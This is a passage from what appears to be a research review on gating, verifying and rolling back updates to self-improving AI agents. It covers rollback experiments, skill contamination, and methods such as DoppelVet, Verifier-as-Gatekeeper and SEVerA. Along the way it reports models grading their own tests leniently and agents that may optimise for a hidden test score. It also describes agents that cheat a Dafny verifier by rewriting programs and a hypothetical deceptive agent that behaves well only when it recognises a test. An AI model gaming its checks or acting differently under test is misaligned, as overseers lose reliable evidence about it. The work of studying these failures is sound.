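| 0% | 1.00 | 0.000 |
| 10% | 0.80 | −0.001 |
| 20% | 0.60 | 0.003 |
| 30% | 0.40 | 0.016 |
| 40% | 0.20 | 0.033 |
| 50% | 0.00 | 0.067 |

The loss grew as the verifier weakened, as predicted, but the result was not statistically significant. The trend vanished or reversed in 23% of resamples of the tasks. A clear answer would take an estimated 220 or so held-out tasks, and the experiment had 20. The reference's choice was also only 0.069 better than the average of the eight prompts, so even a random choice would do little harm on average. A second set of tasks, from retail, showed no trend, but those candidates differed even less.

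The loss was almost zero at strengths down to 0.60, probably because the verifier judged many runs of each prompt and its random errors cancelled out. This is less reassuring for the real judge, whose errors were not random. It repeated the same mistake in every run of a task, so more runs would not have averaged it out.

The experiment also doesn't establish where to set the threshold. Losses began at a strength of 0.41 when the gate averaged 60 runs per prompt, 0.56 with 30 and 0.49 with 15. Wang and Qi therefore give a procedure instead of a number. An operator decides how large a loss is tolerable, measures the loss at different strengths on its own tasks, and takes the lowest strength at which even a pessimistic estimate of the loss stays within the limit. This doesn't work if the candidates are too similar for the loss to show up, as happened in Wang and Qi's own two tests.

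### What a rollback restores

The second condition concerns undoing the change, which Wang and Qi assess with three measures. The first, *g*, indicates whether an undo needs fresh approval. The second, restoration fidelity, is the share of test tasks that have the same outcome after the undo as before the update. The third, the blast radius, is the share of tasks whose outcome changed while the update was live.

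Both shares need a baseline because results vary between runs even when the agent hasn't changed. Two sets of runs of the same agent agreed on 95% of 20 held-out tasks. In a similar comparison on all 50 airline tasks, 8% of the outcomes differed.

Writing back the stored prompt restored the old behaviour. The restored agent agreed with the original on 95% of tasks, which matched the baseline, as expected with identical prompts. This result gives a standard for the harder case, in which nobody has kept the old prompt. To simulate that case, Wang and Qi hid the prompt and asked the optimiser to write an undo. Its three attempts agreed with the original agent on 75%, 83% and 90% of tasks, against a baseline of 98% for that set. The gate refused all three, so the experiment shows what would have happened if the platform had installed them. The attempts were also close rewrites of one another,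 so they are weak evidence about undos in general.

A larger experiment supports the same conclusion. In *EvoUndo*, Sah, Jain and colleagues (2026) had a language model write changes to a simulated harness, each with its own undo. A program then applied each change and its undo in dozens of starting states and checked whether the harness returned to the state it started in. Of 478 changes that improved the agent, 197 (41%) had an undo that failed this check. An undo has to restore the state from before the change, whatever that state was. If a change sets a time limit to 60 seconds, an undo that always sets it to 30 fails wherever the limit used to be 45, or where there was no limit.

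Most of these undos failed because the model lacked the commands it needed. The original commands covered settings, prompts, tools and routing but could not restore files or the order of components in a chain. When Sah and colleagues fed the verifier's findings back to the model, it repaired none of the 197 undos with the original commands and 180 with a richer set. The result applies only to the parts of a harness that the simulation includes, which leaves out external services and irreversible actions.

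Even a perfect rollback does not undo the effects a change had while it was deployed. Wang and Qi deployed three admitted prompt updates, one at a time, on the 50 airline tasks. Outcomes changed on 24%, 28% and 24% of tasks. After subtracting the 8% of normal variation, the average was 17% (95% confidence interval 8% to 27%).

An operator who watched only the average pass rate would have missed this, because the rate barely moved: across all three updates, 20 tasks went from success to failure and 18 from failure to success. The 17% also covers only the test tasks. The platform has to track a live agent's outside actions, such as refunds, separately, where the agent calls its tools.

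### Later updates on top of a bad one

Restoring a stored copy also undoes any other changes made since it was saved. Suppose the airline's agent adopts a bad prompt line on Monday and a useful tool fix on Tuesday, and the operators discover the bad line on Wednesday. If they restore Sunday's copy, they lose the tool fix.

Sah and colleagues simulated this situation 300 times, with one change to undo and a later, valid change to keep. Restoring a snapshot of the whole harness always wiped out the later change. Restoring a snapshot of only the parts that the first change had touched succeeded in all 300 cases when the later change affected other parts, but in only 159 when both changes affected the same part, such as two edits to one list. Undos that the language model wrote succeeded in 243 and 131 cases respectively, and never where the smaller snapshot failed. Operators should therefore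 store copies part by part, and expect more failed undos when updates keep rewriting the same prompt.

In these simulations the later change did not depend on the earlier one, but in a self-improving agent it often will. The agent may turn the bad line into a skill for handling storms, record successes that followed from it and train on those trajectories. Deleting the line does not remove the skill, the records or the effects of the training.

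For an agent's stored beliefs, *Replicating Belief, Not Bits* (2026) defines a rollback that follows such links. If *p* is the faulty belief, the system also removes every belief *b* that rests on it, directly or through others:

$$\text{Desc}(p) = \{\, b : p \in J_b^* \,\}$$

Here $J_b^*$ is the set of everything that supports *b*. Beliefs with no connection to *p* stay, and a repair step may then restore corrected versions of some of the beliefs the system removed. This works only if the agent recorded what supported each belief when it formed that belief. Training produces no such record, because a trajectory's influence spreads across the weights.

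Researchers have studied this problem much less than the changes that cause it. *Always-On Agents* (2026), a survey of agents with lasting memory, counts 127 works on updating stored information and 27 on rolling it back. Even for updates, it identifies the main difficulty as correcting the records derived from the old information. Chen and colleagues likewise found little evidence on repairing what was derived from a bad update, or on whether a repair holds once the agent resumes learning. They note that recovery is harder to prove than an attack. An attacker has to find only one path that works, while the defender has to show that the bad influence is gone from every place where it could resurface.

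### Whether a loop can improve its own verifier

If good verifiers are scarce, the loop could also write and improve them, but this risks loosening the test. In *Self-Authored Verification Is Unreliable in Heuristic Self-Improving Agents*, Guo, Cao and colleagues (2026) had seven language models write programs to play five Atari games. In each of ten rounds, a model could rewrite both the program and the tests that graded it. Guo and colleagues also measured how well the programs played under conditions the models never saw.

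In all 35 combinations of model and game, the model gave itself a final score of at least 0.70 out of 1, but 15 of the programs played worse than random moves. GPT-5.5 gave itself full marks in every game, yet its Seaquest program scored 0 points, where random play earns 68. A model can reach a high score without cheating, because its program can pass tests that are based on the same mistaken idea of the game.

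Rules about how the models could write their tests did not solve this. One rule allowed only changes that made the tests stricter, and another required the program to beat a trivial opponent. In the game Breakout, each rule left four of six models with worse final programs than no rule at all. Guo and colleagues give a general reason:

$$\alpha + \beta \ge 1 - \text{TV}$$

Here α is the chance that a gate rejects a good update, and β is the chance that it accepts a bad one. TV, the total variation distance, measures how different the evidence looks in the two cases, from 0 (identical) to 1 (always distinguishable). If good and bad updates look the same to the agent, TV is 0 and α + β is at least 1, which is no better than tossing a coin. Better reasoning about the same evidence can't overcome this limit, so the gate needs evidence from another source.

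Their own gate adds a small hidden test that the agent can neither see nor edit. It compares the new program with the current one, returns only "accept" or "reject" to the agent, and keeps the old program and its tests if the new one is clearly worse. All six models produced better final programs in Breakout with this gate than with no protection. Gemini 3 Flash, for example, averaged 30.0 points over three runs with the gate and 7.9 without it. When the agent also received its score on the hidden test, five of the six models did worse and none did better, which suggests that an agent can start optimizing for the score itself.

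Much of the benefit came from keeping the old program when tests showed a decline. In a smaller comparison, with four models and the same number of proposals for each method, the average final score was 7.7 without protection, 15.4 with the hidden test, and 13.9 with a gate that used only the agent's own tests but kept the old program when they showed a decline. The hidden test can also be wrong. In one run, its score rose from 12.7 to 14.2 while actual performance fell from 17.6 to 13.8.

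*Veritas* is a more direct attempt to improve a verifier. Its developers, mainly at ByteDance, built a harness in which a language model writes a checking program for a task before any agent has attempted it. The model receives a list of the evidence the program will be able to read, a library of 19,603 rules from fields such as finance, law and air travel, and nine principles for writing checks. One principle is to make each check as loose as possible while still separating correct results from incorrect ones.

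Zhang and colleagues scored the resulting verifiers by their agreement with the benchmarks' official verdicts, after removing tasks on which the official verifier was demonstrably faulty. They used Cohen's kappa, which, like the Matthews correlation, is 1 for perfect agreement and 0 for a verifier that always gives the same answer. *Veritas* reached 0.79 on τ²-bench, while seven ordinary harnesses with the same model ranged from 0.16 to 0.73. On Terminal-Bench, a set of command-line tasks, *Veritas* reached only 0.47, which was still the best result.

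The generated verifiers erred mostly by being too strict, accepting only 45% of the reference solutions on Terminal-Bench. When deciding which updates to keep, rejecting a good one is less dangerous than accepting a bad one, but rejecting more than half of the good updates would badly slow the self-improvement loop. The rule library did not help by itself. Without the nine principles, the model used it to write additional checks that rejected correct work, and agreement on τ²-bench fell from 0.79 to 0.25.

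Zhang and colleagues also ran *Veritas* through a self-improvement loop. In each round, the loop proposed one edit to the harness and kept it if the new verifiers agreed more closely with the official verdicts on a separate set of tasks. It kept four edits in 32 rounds.

| Rounds | Who proposed the edits | Condition for keeping an edit | Edits kept |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1–11 | A language model | Average agreement rises and no benchmark gets worse; no significance test | 2, for all benchmarks |
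| 12–25 | The researchers | A gain beyond normal variation on one benchmark, and a confirming run | 2, each for one benchmark only |
| 26–32 | The researchers, except for one round | A statistically significant gain, and a confirming run | None |

A language model proposed the two general edits, each of which added one of the nine principles. Both passed under a rule that a lucky run could satisfy, and no edit passed once the rule became strict. The strict rounds were few and tried different kinds of edits, so they don't prove that the verifier had reached its limit. Zhang and colleagues tested the principles only by removing all nine together, so the separate contribution of these two is unknown. But most of what makes *Veritas* better than its rivals came from its designers, not the loop.

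The loop also needed the official verdicts to tell whether a new verifier was better, so it had to practise on tasks that already had a verifier to improve one for tasks that didn't. Zhang and colleagues have not yet used the generated verifiers to run another agent's self-improvement, so it is still unclear whether closer agreement with the official verdicts leads to better updates.

### Where the rule does not reach

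Wang and Qi's rule comes from one company's platform, and they formulated it after building much of what it describes. Their experiments used a benchmark instead of live customers. The rule also depends on the verifier checking the right thing. The verdicts of a judge evaluating airline agents may match a database check perfectly, yet the judge may still be unable to tell an agent that keeps a passenger's medical details private from one that shares them, because both leave the same bookings in the database.

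Wang and Qi address only ordinary mistakes, in which the gate admits an update it should have rejected. They exclude deceptive or hostile agents. An agent that behaved well whenever it recognised a test would pass a strong verifier, because the verifier checks only the agent's behaviour during the test. Restoring a stored copy would not help much either if that earlier version was already deceptive.

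## Harmful changes that pass the ordinary tests

Some harmful updates get past a verifier because it never receives the evidence that would expose them. *DoppelVet* (Duan, Yin and colleagues, 2026) calls two updates verifier-equivalent if everything the verifier reads about them is identical. One can still be harmful and the other safe. A high measured verifier strength does not rule this out, because the reference used to measure it may miss the same harm.

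### Two routes past the sushi

Duan and colleagues use the example of a small grid world that Krakovna, Orseau and colleagues (2018) designed for *Penalizing side effects using stepwise relative reachability*. An agent has to cross a sushi restaurant to reach a goal square. A conveyor belt moves a dish one square after each of the agent's actions, and a hungry customer eats the sushi if it reaches the end of the belt. If the agent steps onto the dish's square, it knocks the dish off the belt. The agent can reach the goal in the same number of steps whether or not it does this.

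Duan and colleagues ran every candidate program in this world. Four of them earned a task reward of 50 in 5 steps. On a separate safety score, two of the four got 50 and the other two got 0. The verifier receives only the reward and the number of steps, so its input is the same for all four programs.

Harmful changes that passed the ordinary tests turned up in four of the six grid worlds studied. Among written notes for customer-service agents, 28 of the 168 pairs that led to identical task rewards differed in whether the agent broke a safety rule.

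### Why a better threshold cannot help

The proof that no rule can separate such updates takes one line. Let $r(u)$ be everything the verifier reads about update $u$, and let $g$ be the rule that turns these readings into a decision. For two verifier-equivalent updates $u$ and $v$:

$$r(u) = r(v) \;\Rightarrow\; g(r(u)) = g(r(v))$$

A rule gives the same answer whenever it receives the same input. Raising the threshold changes $g$, but both updates still get the same decision, so a gate can only keep all four sushi programs or none of them. Calibration, which adjusts the verifier's scores to match real frequencies, can't separate them either, because it only applies another function $c$ before the rule, and $g(c(r(u)))$ still equals $g(c(r(v)))$. Even a partly random verifier would accept both updates with the same probability. Guo and colleagues derived a limit for self-written tests, and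 this is its extreme case, where good and bad updates look exactly alike.

The proof doesn't show that every group of equivalent updates contains a harmful one. It also applies only to rules whose only input is $r$. A judge given the whole trajectory has a record of the dish leaving the belt, but only an experiment can show whether it will classify this as avoidable harm.

### How DoppelVet works

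DoppelVet gives the judge something to compare the trajectory with. Suppose the airline's agent proposes to remember, "To change a booking, look it up and then change it." A very similar note might add that the agent must first confirm the passenger's identity. Both notes lead to the correct booking, but the two trajectories side by side make the missing identity check easy to notice. DoppelVet produces such pairs automatically:

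1. It copies the agent's current state, runs the proposed update on a fixed set of tasks and records everything that the ordinary verifier reads.
2. It generates alternatives to the update. With small programs it can go through all of them. With written notes, it changes a single condition, such as a check that has to come before a tool call. It keeps only the alternatives for which the verifier's evidence is exactly the same.
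3. From these it picks the one that behaves most differently. In the grid worlds, the difference is the share of board squares that don't match plus the share of steps with different rewards. In conversations, half of it comes from the order of the tool calls and half from the full text. If no alternative behaves differently, DoppelVet abstains.
4. It runs the update and the alternative from the same starting state and shows both trajectories to a language model. This judge rates how much risk the update adds compared with the alternative. Since such judges can favour whichever text comes first, it rates the pair in both orders, and DoppelVet averages the two scores.
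5. It admits the update if the average risk is low, rejects it if the risk is high, and abstains in between or when the two orders lead to different verdicts. An admitted update must also pass fixed checks, for example on its format.

When DoppelVet abstains, the agent stays unchanged. The search never uses the hidden safety scores, so step 3 assumes that harm will show up where behaviour differs most. This held in the grid worlds, where DoppelVet ranked a harmful alternative first whenever one existed. The result is less impressive in Sokoban, where a random pick would have found one 85.6% of the time.

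Running the alternatives takes most of the compute. With $N$ alternatives and $m$ tasks, the search takes about $N \times m$ runs, plus $m$ for the update itself. Twenty alternatives on ten tasks would take 210 runs of the agent for one proposed update, followed by two calls to the judge.

### How well it detects harmful updates

Duan and colleagues measure detection by the area under the receiver operating characteristic curve (AUC). The AUC is the probability that the judge gives a randomly chosen harmful update a higher risk score than a randomly chosen safe one. Guessing gives 0.5, and a perfect ranking gives 1. The AUC doesn't depend on where the operator sets the threshold.

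The study tested nine language models as judges. Each model's baseline is the same model reading the update's trajectory on its own, which uses more information than a verifier that reads only reward and length.

| Judge | Grid worlds, one trajectory | Grid worlds, DoppelVet | Tool use, one trajectory | Tool use, DoppelVet |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4.1 | 0.493 | 0.925 | 0.674 | 0.855 |
| Claude Sonnet 5 | 0.839 | 0.967 | 0.758 | 0.864 |
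| GPT-5.6 Sol | 0.983 | 0.984 | 0.752 | 0.940 |
| Claude Opus 5 | 0.994 | 0.996 | 0.895 | 0.937 |
| Mean of all nine | 0.762 | 0.940 | 0.681 | 0.826 |

In the grid worlds, the comparison substantially improves weaker judges but adds almost nothing to the strongest two, which recognise the harm from a single trajectory. In tool use, which is harder, it helps even the strongest judges. But Claude Opus 5 reading one trajectory does better than the average judge with a comparison, so a better model can replace part of the method.

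The tool-use figures come from a test that is easier than live use. The set has 265 pairs, 40 of them with a harmful update, and in every pair the second trajectory came from an agent that lacked the new note and had already passed the safety checks. In live use, DoppelVet would have to build its own alternative without knowing whether it was safe. When the researchers had it build the pairs, the judge picked the safer note in only 17 of the 28 pairs that differed in safety, and random guessing would do at least that well about 17% of the time.

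Part of the benefit may come simply from seeing any safe example. On ATBench, a public set of tool-use trajectories with human-checked safety labels, the judge's AUC was 0.646 when it saw only the trajectory being judged and 0.771 when it also saw a safe trajectory from a similar task. Using a randomly chosen safe trajectory instead raised the AUC to 0.717, more than half of the gain.

Showing a judge both trajectories isn't always enough, because the wording of the question matters too. Duan and colleagues also tested judges that saw both trajectories but were asked for an absolute rating instead of a comparison. In the grid worlds, Qwen2.5-32B scored slightly higher with this question than with DoppelVet's (0.983 versus 0.970), but GPT-4.1 fell from 0.925 to 0.391 and GPT-4o from 0.922 to 0.648.

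DoppelVet's choices had only a small effect when the agent used the notes. Duan and colleagues had each method choose between notes with equal rewards, then ran the agent in 176 new retail and airline conversations. The agent broke a rule in 34 of them with DoppelVet's choices and in 40 with the original verifier's. Where the choice of note made a difference, DoppelVet chose the safer one in 16 of 24 cases and the original verifier in 11.

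### Ten rounds of self-improvement

In the grid worlds, Duan and colleagues started with 464 programs and put each through ten updates, with every accepted update becoming the next starting point. They switched off monitoring and rollback, so only the gate protected the agent.

| What decided whether to keep an update | Kept at least one harmful update | Fell below the initial safety score at some point | Below it at the end |
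|---|---|---|---|
| The loop's original rule | 47.41% | 30.39% | 7.76% |
| A judge reading one trajectory | 19.40% | 10.78% | 4.74% |
| DoppelVet | 0.86% | 0.43% | 0.00% |

The number of programs that became less safe at some point fell from 141 to 2. But simply letting a judge read the trajectory brought the number down to 50, which is about two thirds of that improvement. DoppelVet also kept 89.58% of the safe updates it could have kept, which matters because a gate that rejected everything would also prevent any decline in safety. The grid worlds suit the method unusually well because their programs are small enough to search completely.

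### Skills that help at first and then contaminate

DoppelVet examines one update at a time, but updates can also do damage as they accumulate. *When Self-Evolution Backfires* (Shang, Xu and colleagues, 2026) followed an agent that learned from 50 command-line tasks in Terminal-Bench 2. After each round, the agent's model turned its trajectories into skills, each a short text with a name, advice and a note on when to use it. The literature also uses the word "skill" for anything from code to trained weights, and *Dynamic Agent Skills* (Li, 2026) distinguishes six meanings. In the version without a gate, every skill went into the prompt for all later rounds.

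| Round | Tasks solved without a gate | Skills in the prompt | Tasks solved with the gate | Skills in the prompt |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 48% | 35 | 52% | 5 |
| 2 | 60% | 68 | 58% | 15 |
| 3 | 62% | 105 | 62% | 25 |
| 4 | 52% | 141 | 68% | 30 |
| 5 | 50% | 179 | 72% | 37 |

With three general skills written by people and no learning, the agent solved 46% of the tasks. After five rounds of unchecked learning, it did only slightly better, having peaked in round 3. On tasks the benchmark rates as hard, its success rate fell from 53% in round 2 to 35%.

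Shang and colleagues call this contamination. Some skills lower the success rate on their own. Others are harmless alone but give conflicting advice when they appear together. Testing each skill separately can't detect these conflicts.

The size of the pool could also explain the decline, since 179 pieces of advice may distract a model even if all are sound. *Skill-Use* (2026) tested agents with libraries of 1, 10, 20 and 30 skills, with only one relevant to the task in each. Performance dropped between 1 and 10 skills and then hardly changed, mostly because the models stopped calling any skill. If that pattern holds for larger pools, size alone wouldn't explain a decline that begins after 105 skills, though 30 is far fewer than 179. *SkillFlow* (2026) also points to quality, since wrong skills from early rounds kept lowering later performance in its tests, and small, well-revised libraries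 worked best.

### Why deleting the bad skill is not enough

An obvious repair is to find the bad skills and delete them. Shang and colleagues explain with two formulas why this may come too late:

$$S_r \sim \pi(\cdot \mid M_{r-1}), \qquad M_r = M_{r-1} \cup G(S_r)$$

Here $M_{r-1}$ is the pool of skills after the previous round. The process $\pi$ draws on that pool to write the new skills $S_r$, and the gate $G$ selects which of them to add to it. Without a gate, all of them are added. A faulty skill can therefore pass its mistake on to later skills, which remain after the faulty one is deleted.

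In one case, a faulty skill for resolving conflicts in the version-control program git appeared in round 3. In round 4, the agent derived two more skills from it, one for merging code and one for rebasing it. After the researchers deleted the original, the other two stayed in the skill pool, and the agent kept failing four of seven git-related test tasks.

Performance across the whole pool had fallen 12.3 percentage points from its peak. Deleting the eight harmful source skills recovered 1.7 points. An idealised cleanup that also removed everything derived from them recovered 6.7 points, only about half of the loss. Attackers can exploit the same weakness. Chen and colleagues cite an attack called SkillJack, in which 80% of the attacks that worked through a skill still worked after the poisoned records behind it were deleted.

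An operator who had saved the pool of text files from round 3 could restore it and recover the earlier performance, but would lose every good skill learned since. Shang and colleagues therefore overstate the problem when they call contamination "structurally irreversible". Rollbacks that follow the links between entries, as in *Replicating Belief, Not Bits*, are more selective. In *MEMOREPAIR*, Zhao, Dai and colleagues (2026) tested a rollback of this kind for agent memory that also rebuilds what it can from sound material. Six ordinary memory systems left 69.8% to 94.3% of the affected entries in use. This method left none, which follows from their assumption that the agent has a complete record of what it derived each entry from. Rebuilding restored only 5% to 45% of the candidates for repair, depending on the benchmark and the kind of change.

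Such records are still rare. Of the 435 works in the survey *Always-On Agents*, 153 deal with where stored information came from, mostly by keeping a log. A log by itself doesn't let a deletion reach everything derived from an entry. *When Evidence Changes* (2026) lists newer systems that do more, including MemLineage, which stores a graph of derivations, and MemTX, which repairs derived entries after a retraction.

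### Three critics and a selection step

Verifier-as-Gatekeeper, the gate that Shang and colleagues propose, keeps every new skill out of the prompt until it has passed three checks:

- A program checks that the skill has all the required fields in the right format.
- The agent works on held-out tasks with and without the skill. The skill passes if it doesn't lower the success rate.
- A language model looks for invented facts, contradictions with existing skills and unsafe recommendations.

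A selection step then tests the passing skills in combination. The system starts with an empty set and repeatedly adds the skill that most raises the agent's success on the held-out tasks, stopping when no remaining skill helps. Only the selected skills enter the prompt.

The second check and the selection both require running the agent, which is itself a language model. An estimate for one combination of skills averages three replays. If each replay covers all 14 held-out tasks, at roughly 0.8 million tokens (pieces of text) per task, one estimate takes about 34 million tokens. Shang and colleagues describe the gate as cheap because only the third check needs a language model as a reviewer, but that reasoning doesn't account for running the agent.

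Removing the held-out runs lowered the final result the most, from 72% to 62%. Removing the selection step lowered it to 64% and left 58 skills in the prompt instead of 37. The extra 21 had all passed the individual checks, which supports the idea that skills that are harmless alone can clash. The result was 68% without the language model's review, a difference of two tasks out of 50, and 70% without the format check, a difference of one task.

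The evidence for the gate is weaker than it looks from the curves. The confidence intervals are about 30 points wide and overlap in the middle rounds. Shang and colleagues argue that chance could not produce two curves with such different shapes, but they don't report repeating the whole five-round process. The 72% was also measured on the tasks the agent had learned its skills from. On 25 tasks it had never seen, the gated skills raised the same model's result from 32% to 44%, a gain of three tasks, and raised the results of four other models by 8 to 16 points. Shang and colleagues give no ungated result for these 25 tasks. On a different benchmark of 200 simpler command-line problems, the agent solved 69.0% with the gated skills, 65.5% with the ungated ones and 57.5% with the three hand-written ones. The ungated skills, though supposedly contaminated, were therefore still clearly better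 than no learning on that benchmark.

A gate can also look effective merely because it accepts few updates. *Beyond Endpoint Performance* (Lin, Liu and colleagues, 2026) tested acceptance checks on agents that learn to trade in a simulated market. The checks halved the rate of updates that made the agent worse at trading, from 12.4% to 6.2%, but raised the rate of missed improvements from zero to 16.5%. With or without the checks, the validation results behind the decisions agreed with performance on unseen tasks only about 56% of the time. Lin and colleagues conclude that the checks made learning more stable mainly by accepting fewer updates, without identifying good ones more accurately. This can't fully explain the results of Verifier-as-Gatekeeper, whose agent ended ten points above the best ungated round, but it may account for part of the benefit.

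### How the two methods compare

The two gates test for different kinds of harm. Verifier-as-Gatekeeper's held-out runs measure whether the agent completes its tasks, so both routes past the sushi would pass. The language model that reviews the skill's text could reject the skill only if the text showed what would happen to the dish. DoppelVet is meant to catch harm that these checks miss, but it has no step for finding conflicting skills.

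Duan and colleagues compared DoppelVet with Verifier-as-Gatekeeper on their own test sets, using Qwen2.5-32B as the judge for both. In the grid worlds, DoppelVet had an AUC of 0.970 and Verifier-as-Gatekeeper had 0.796. On 175 pairs of retail conversations, DoppelVet had 0.694 and Verifier-as-Gatekeeper had 0.594. In the ten-round loop, 6.68% of programs became less safe at some point under Verifier-as-Gatekeeper, compared with 0.43% under DoppelVet. The judge processed more than twice as much text for Verifier-as-Gatekeeper in the grid worlds, so the amount of text doesn't explain the gap there.

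Duan and colleagues tested their own version of Shang and colleagues' system, in which four critics each read the update's trajectory without an alternative beside it. This version lacked joint selection of skills, one of the two parts that mattered most in Shang and colleagues' tests. The updates in the grid-world set also have matching task results, so a check on task success can't detect a difference. The comparison is good evidence that several critics' opinions on one trajectory are less useful than a single comparison of two trajectories. It doesn't show which gate would better protect a growing pool of skills, because Duan and colleagues didn't run DoppelVet on such a pool.

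### What a comparison leaves open

DoppelVet can show which of two updates is less safe, but Duan and colleagues acknowledge that this does not certify the other as safe. For example, if every program that reaches the goal in five steps knocks the sushi off the belt, the comparison flags little in any of them. An operator who needs an absolute standard has to add one, such as a rule that the agent must never cancel a booking without the passenger's consent.

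The method also depends on being able to rerun the same situation. An airline can reset a test database and simulate a passenger, but it can't take back a refund or get a real passenger to react a second time as if nothing had happened. Where an update affects such things, the comparison is only as good as the simulation. Exact matches can also be hard to find. Two updates will often get the same result from a verifier that reports only pass or fail, but seldom from one with a finely graded score, and DoppelVet abstains if it finds no match. Duan and colleagues tried the method on small programs and written notes, but not on new weights, for which it is far less clear how to generate a similar alternative.

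Replaying past tasks can't reveal harm that occurs only outside them, such as on a storm day missing from the airline's tests. A harmful update may therefore go unnoticed for a long time before a task triggers it. A formal specification can cover situations that nobody has tested, provided that someone has written down the property that matters. Chen and colleagues cite SkillMisevo-Bench, a benchmark on which all 21 self-improving configurations wrote unsafe skills. In 19 of them the agent later retrieved such a skill, and in 15 the harm persisted in a fresh session. A test that checked only for harm in the fresh session would have passed the other six, even though they had also written unsafe skills.

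## Guarantees from proofs and from statistical tests

Suppose the airline tests a new version of its agent on 300 randomly chosen conversations and finds no broken rules. As with the verifier tested on 59 failed tasks, this result only puts an upper limit on the likely error rate, here about 1%. At 50,000 conversations a month, the agent could still break a rule nearly 500 times. A larger test with no broken rules would lower that number, but never to zero.

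A mathematical proof can guarantee that an agent never breaks a rule, but only if someone has written the rule down exactly. *SEVerA* (Banerjee, Xu and colleagues, 2026) combines such proofs with self-improvement. In this system, a language model called the planner writes an agent as a program. The system keeps the program only if a proof checker shows that it obeys a written specification on every valid input.

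### Reward within a hard limit

The problem that SEVerA solves looks like this:

$$f^* = \arg\max_f \frac{1}{|D|}\sum_{x \in D} R(x, f(x)) \quad \text{subject to} \quad \forall x:\ \Phi(x) \Rightarrow \Psi(x, f(x))$$

The left half is the usual aim of a self-improvement loop, which is to find the agent *f* with the highest average reward *R* on a set *D* of training tasks. The right half is the specification, where Φ defines which inputs are valid and Ψ is the condition the agent's output has to meet. The reward is measured only on the training tasks, but the specification has to hold for every valid input, including untested ones such as a storm day.

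One of the four kinds of task shows why the second half is necessary. Dafny is a programming language with a built-in verifier, which tries to prove that a program does what its specification requires. The verifier often needs hints, which the agent must write. An agent can cheat by changing the program into one that is easier to verify. The specification for the agent's output therefore requires a readable program identical to the original except for the hints.

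For airline and retail customer service, the specification applies to each tool call. The checker comes from Agent-C, an earlier system for enforcing rules on tool use. It checks whether company policy allows the proposed next call, given the calls made so far. For example, the agent may have to confirm a customer's identity before it opens a booking.

SEVerA works in four stages. In the first, ideation, the planner designs the agent's calls to a language model and attaches a contract to each, a condition that the answer must meet. In the search stage, the planner combines these calls with ordinary functions into a complete Dafny program. In the verification stage, Dafny's verifier checks the program. If the proof fails, the planner receives the part of the program where it failed and tries again.

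Programs that pass go on to the learning stage. If the weights are accessible, the system trains the models inside the program to earn more reward and meet their contracts more often. It then runs the best agent so far on the training tasks and gives the planner the low-reward trajectories as the starting point for the next attempt. When the search budget runs out, the system returns the verified agent with the highest reward, or nothing if no program passed.

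### A model call with a guard

No verifier can predict what a model with billions of weights will answer. SEVerA gets around this by never letting the program call a model directly. Each call goes through a guard, which works as follows:

1. It builds a prompt and takes one answer from the model.
2. A short program checks the answer against the contract. If the answer passes, the guard returns it.
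3. If the answer fails, the guard adds the conditions that it broke to the prompt and asks again.
4. After a fixed number of failed tries, the guard runs a fallback, an ordinary piece of code that Dafny has already proved to meet the contract.

Fallbacks are usually crude. When the agent should add hints to a program, the fallback returns the program unchanged. When the agent should choose a number between two limits, the fallback moves the model's last number to the nearest limit.

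Suppose 60% of a model's answers meet the contract and the guard allows four tries. The fallback is needed only if all four fail:

$$0.4^4 = 0.0256$$

That is about 2.6% of calls. The tests allowed five tries, which would lower the figure to 1%. This assumes that each try has the same chance of success, regardless of earlier tries. If the model always succeeds on 60% of the requests and always fails on the rest, retrying doesn't help and the fallback handles the other 40%.

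Telling the model what was wrong reduces repeated failures. On HumanEvalDafny, a set of programs that need hints, the fallback produced 5.1% of the final outputs with this feedback and 9.1% without it. The fallback produced 2.1% of the outputs on school maths problems but 21.6% on airline tasks, where a small model had to follow a complicated policy.

### Why new weights cannot break the contract

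Let $g_\theta$ be a guarded call to a model with weights θ, and let Φ and Ψ now stand for the contract of that one call. Banerjee and colleagues prove that

$$\forall \theta,\ \forall x:\ \Phi(x) \Rightarrow \Psi(x, g_\theta(x))$$

Every answer either passed the check, and so meets the contract, or came from the fallback, which was already proved to meet it. The contract therefore holds whatever the weights are. Retraining changes only how often the fallback is used, so the verifier can rely on the contract when proving the whole program.

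Safety training doesn't offer this protection, since ordinary self-training eroded refusals in the tests by Shao and colleagues. But the contract doesn't protect the agent's usefulness. If retraining made every answer fail the check, the agent would still obey its rules but would run only fallbacks, which alone solved just 5.4% of the airline tasks. The contract's protection also ends if the loop can edit the guard, and a rewritten program needs a new proof.

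The models' weights did not change in the customer-service and Dafny experiments. Training on customer service was too expensive because the conversations were long, and the Dafny agent used Claude Sonnet 4.5, whose weights are not public. Banerjee and colleagues retrained a model only on the maths problems, where accuracy rose from 53.2% to 66.0%, with no violations before or after retraining.

### Results on tasks the agent had not seen

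The table gives the share of tasks solved on four kinds of problem. On HumanEvalDafny, a program counts as solved only if the proof succeeds and the original code is intact. On GSM-Symbolic, the agent writes a formula for each maths problem. The "best rival" is an earlier system from outside the SEVerA project.

| Benchmark | Model alone | Best rival | SEVerA | Violations, model alone | Violations, SEVerA |
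|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| HumanEvalDafny | 73.7% | 86.9% | 97.0% | 8.1% | 0% |
| GSM-Symbolic | 38.3% | 44.7% | 66.0% | 10.6% | 0% |
| τ²-bench, retail | 11.3% | 42.2% | 53.6% | 76.3% | 0% |
| τ²-bench, airline | 13.2% | 39.4% | 52.6% | 68.4% | 0% |

SEVerA's zero violation counts follow from its design. They show that the software behaves as the theorem guarantees, but they can't show that the rules are good, because the guard and the scoring apply the same specification. Agent-C also had no violations in customer service, so SEVerA's advantage there is that it solves more tasks.

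This advantage is less certain than the zeros. 38 airline tasks remain for testing after excluding the training tasks and the planner's examples, so SEVerA's lead over Agent-C is five tasks. In its developers' tests, Agent-C with Claude Sonnet 4.5 solved 47.3%, about two tasks fewer than SEVerA solved with a much smaller model.

Banerjee and colleagues attribute the higher scores to the specification, which rules out shortcuts, pushing the planner toward better programs. When they withheld the specification, the same loop solved 44.7% of the airline tasks and had a violation rate of 25.5%. But without it the planner also knew less about the airline's policy, so the comparison doesn't isolate the effect of the proof. On HumanEvalDafny, much of the gain came from the feedback after rejected answers. Without that feedback, the guarded agent solved 88.8%, barely more than the best rival.

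A proof can also be impossible to find. SEVerA found a verified program for 33 of 35 problems that asked for a formula to fit noisy measurements. Two established methods always returned a formula, but one broke the specification in about a third of the problems and the other in almost two thirds.

### What the proof takes on trust

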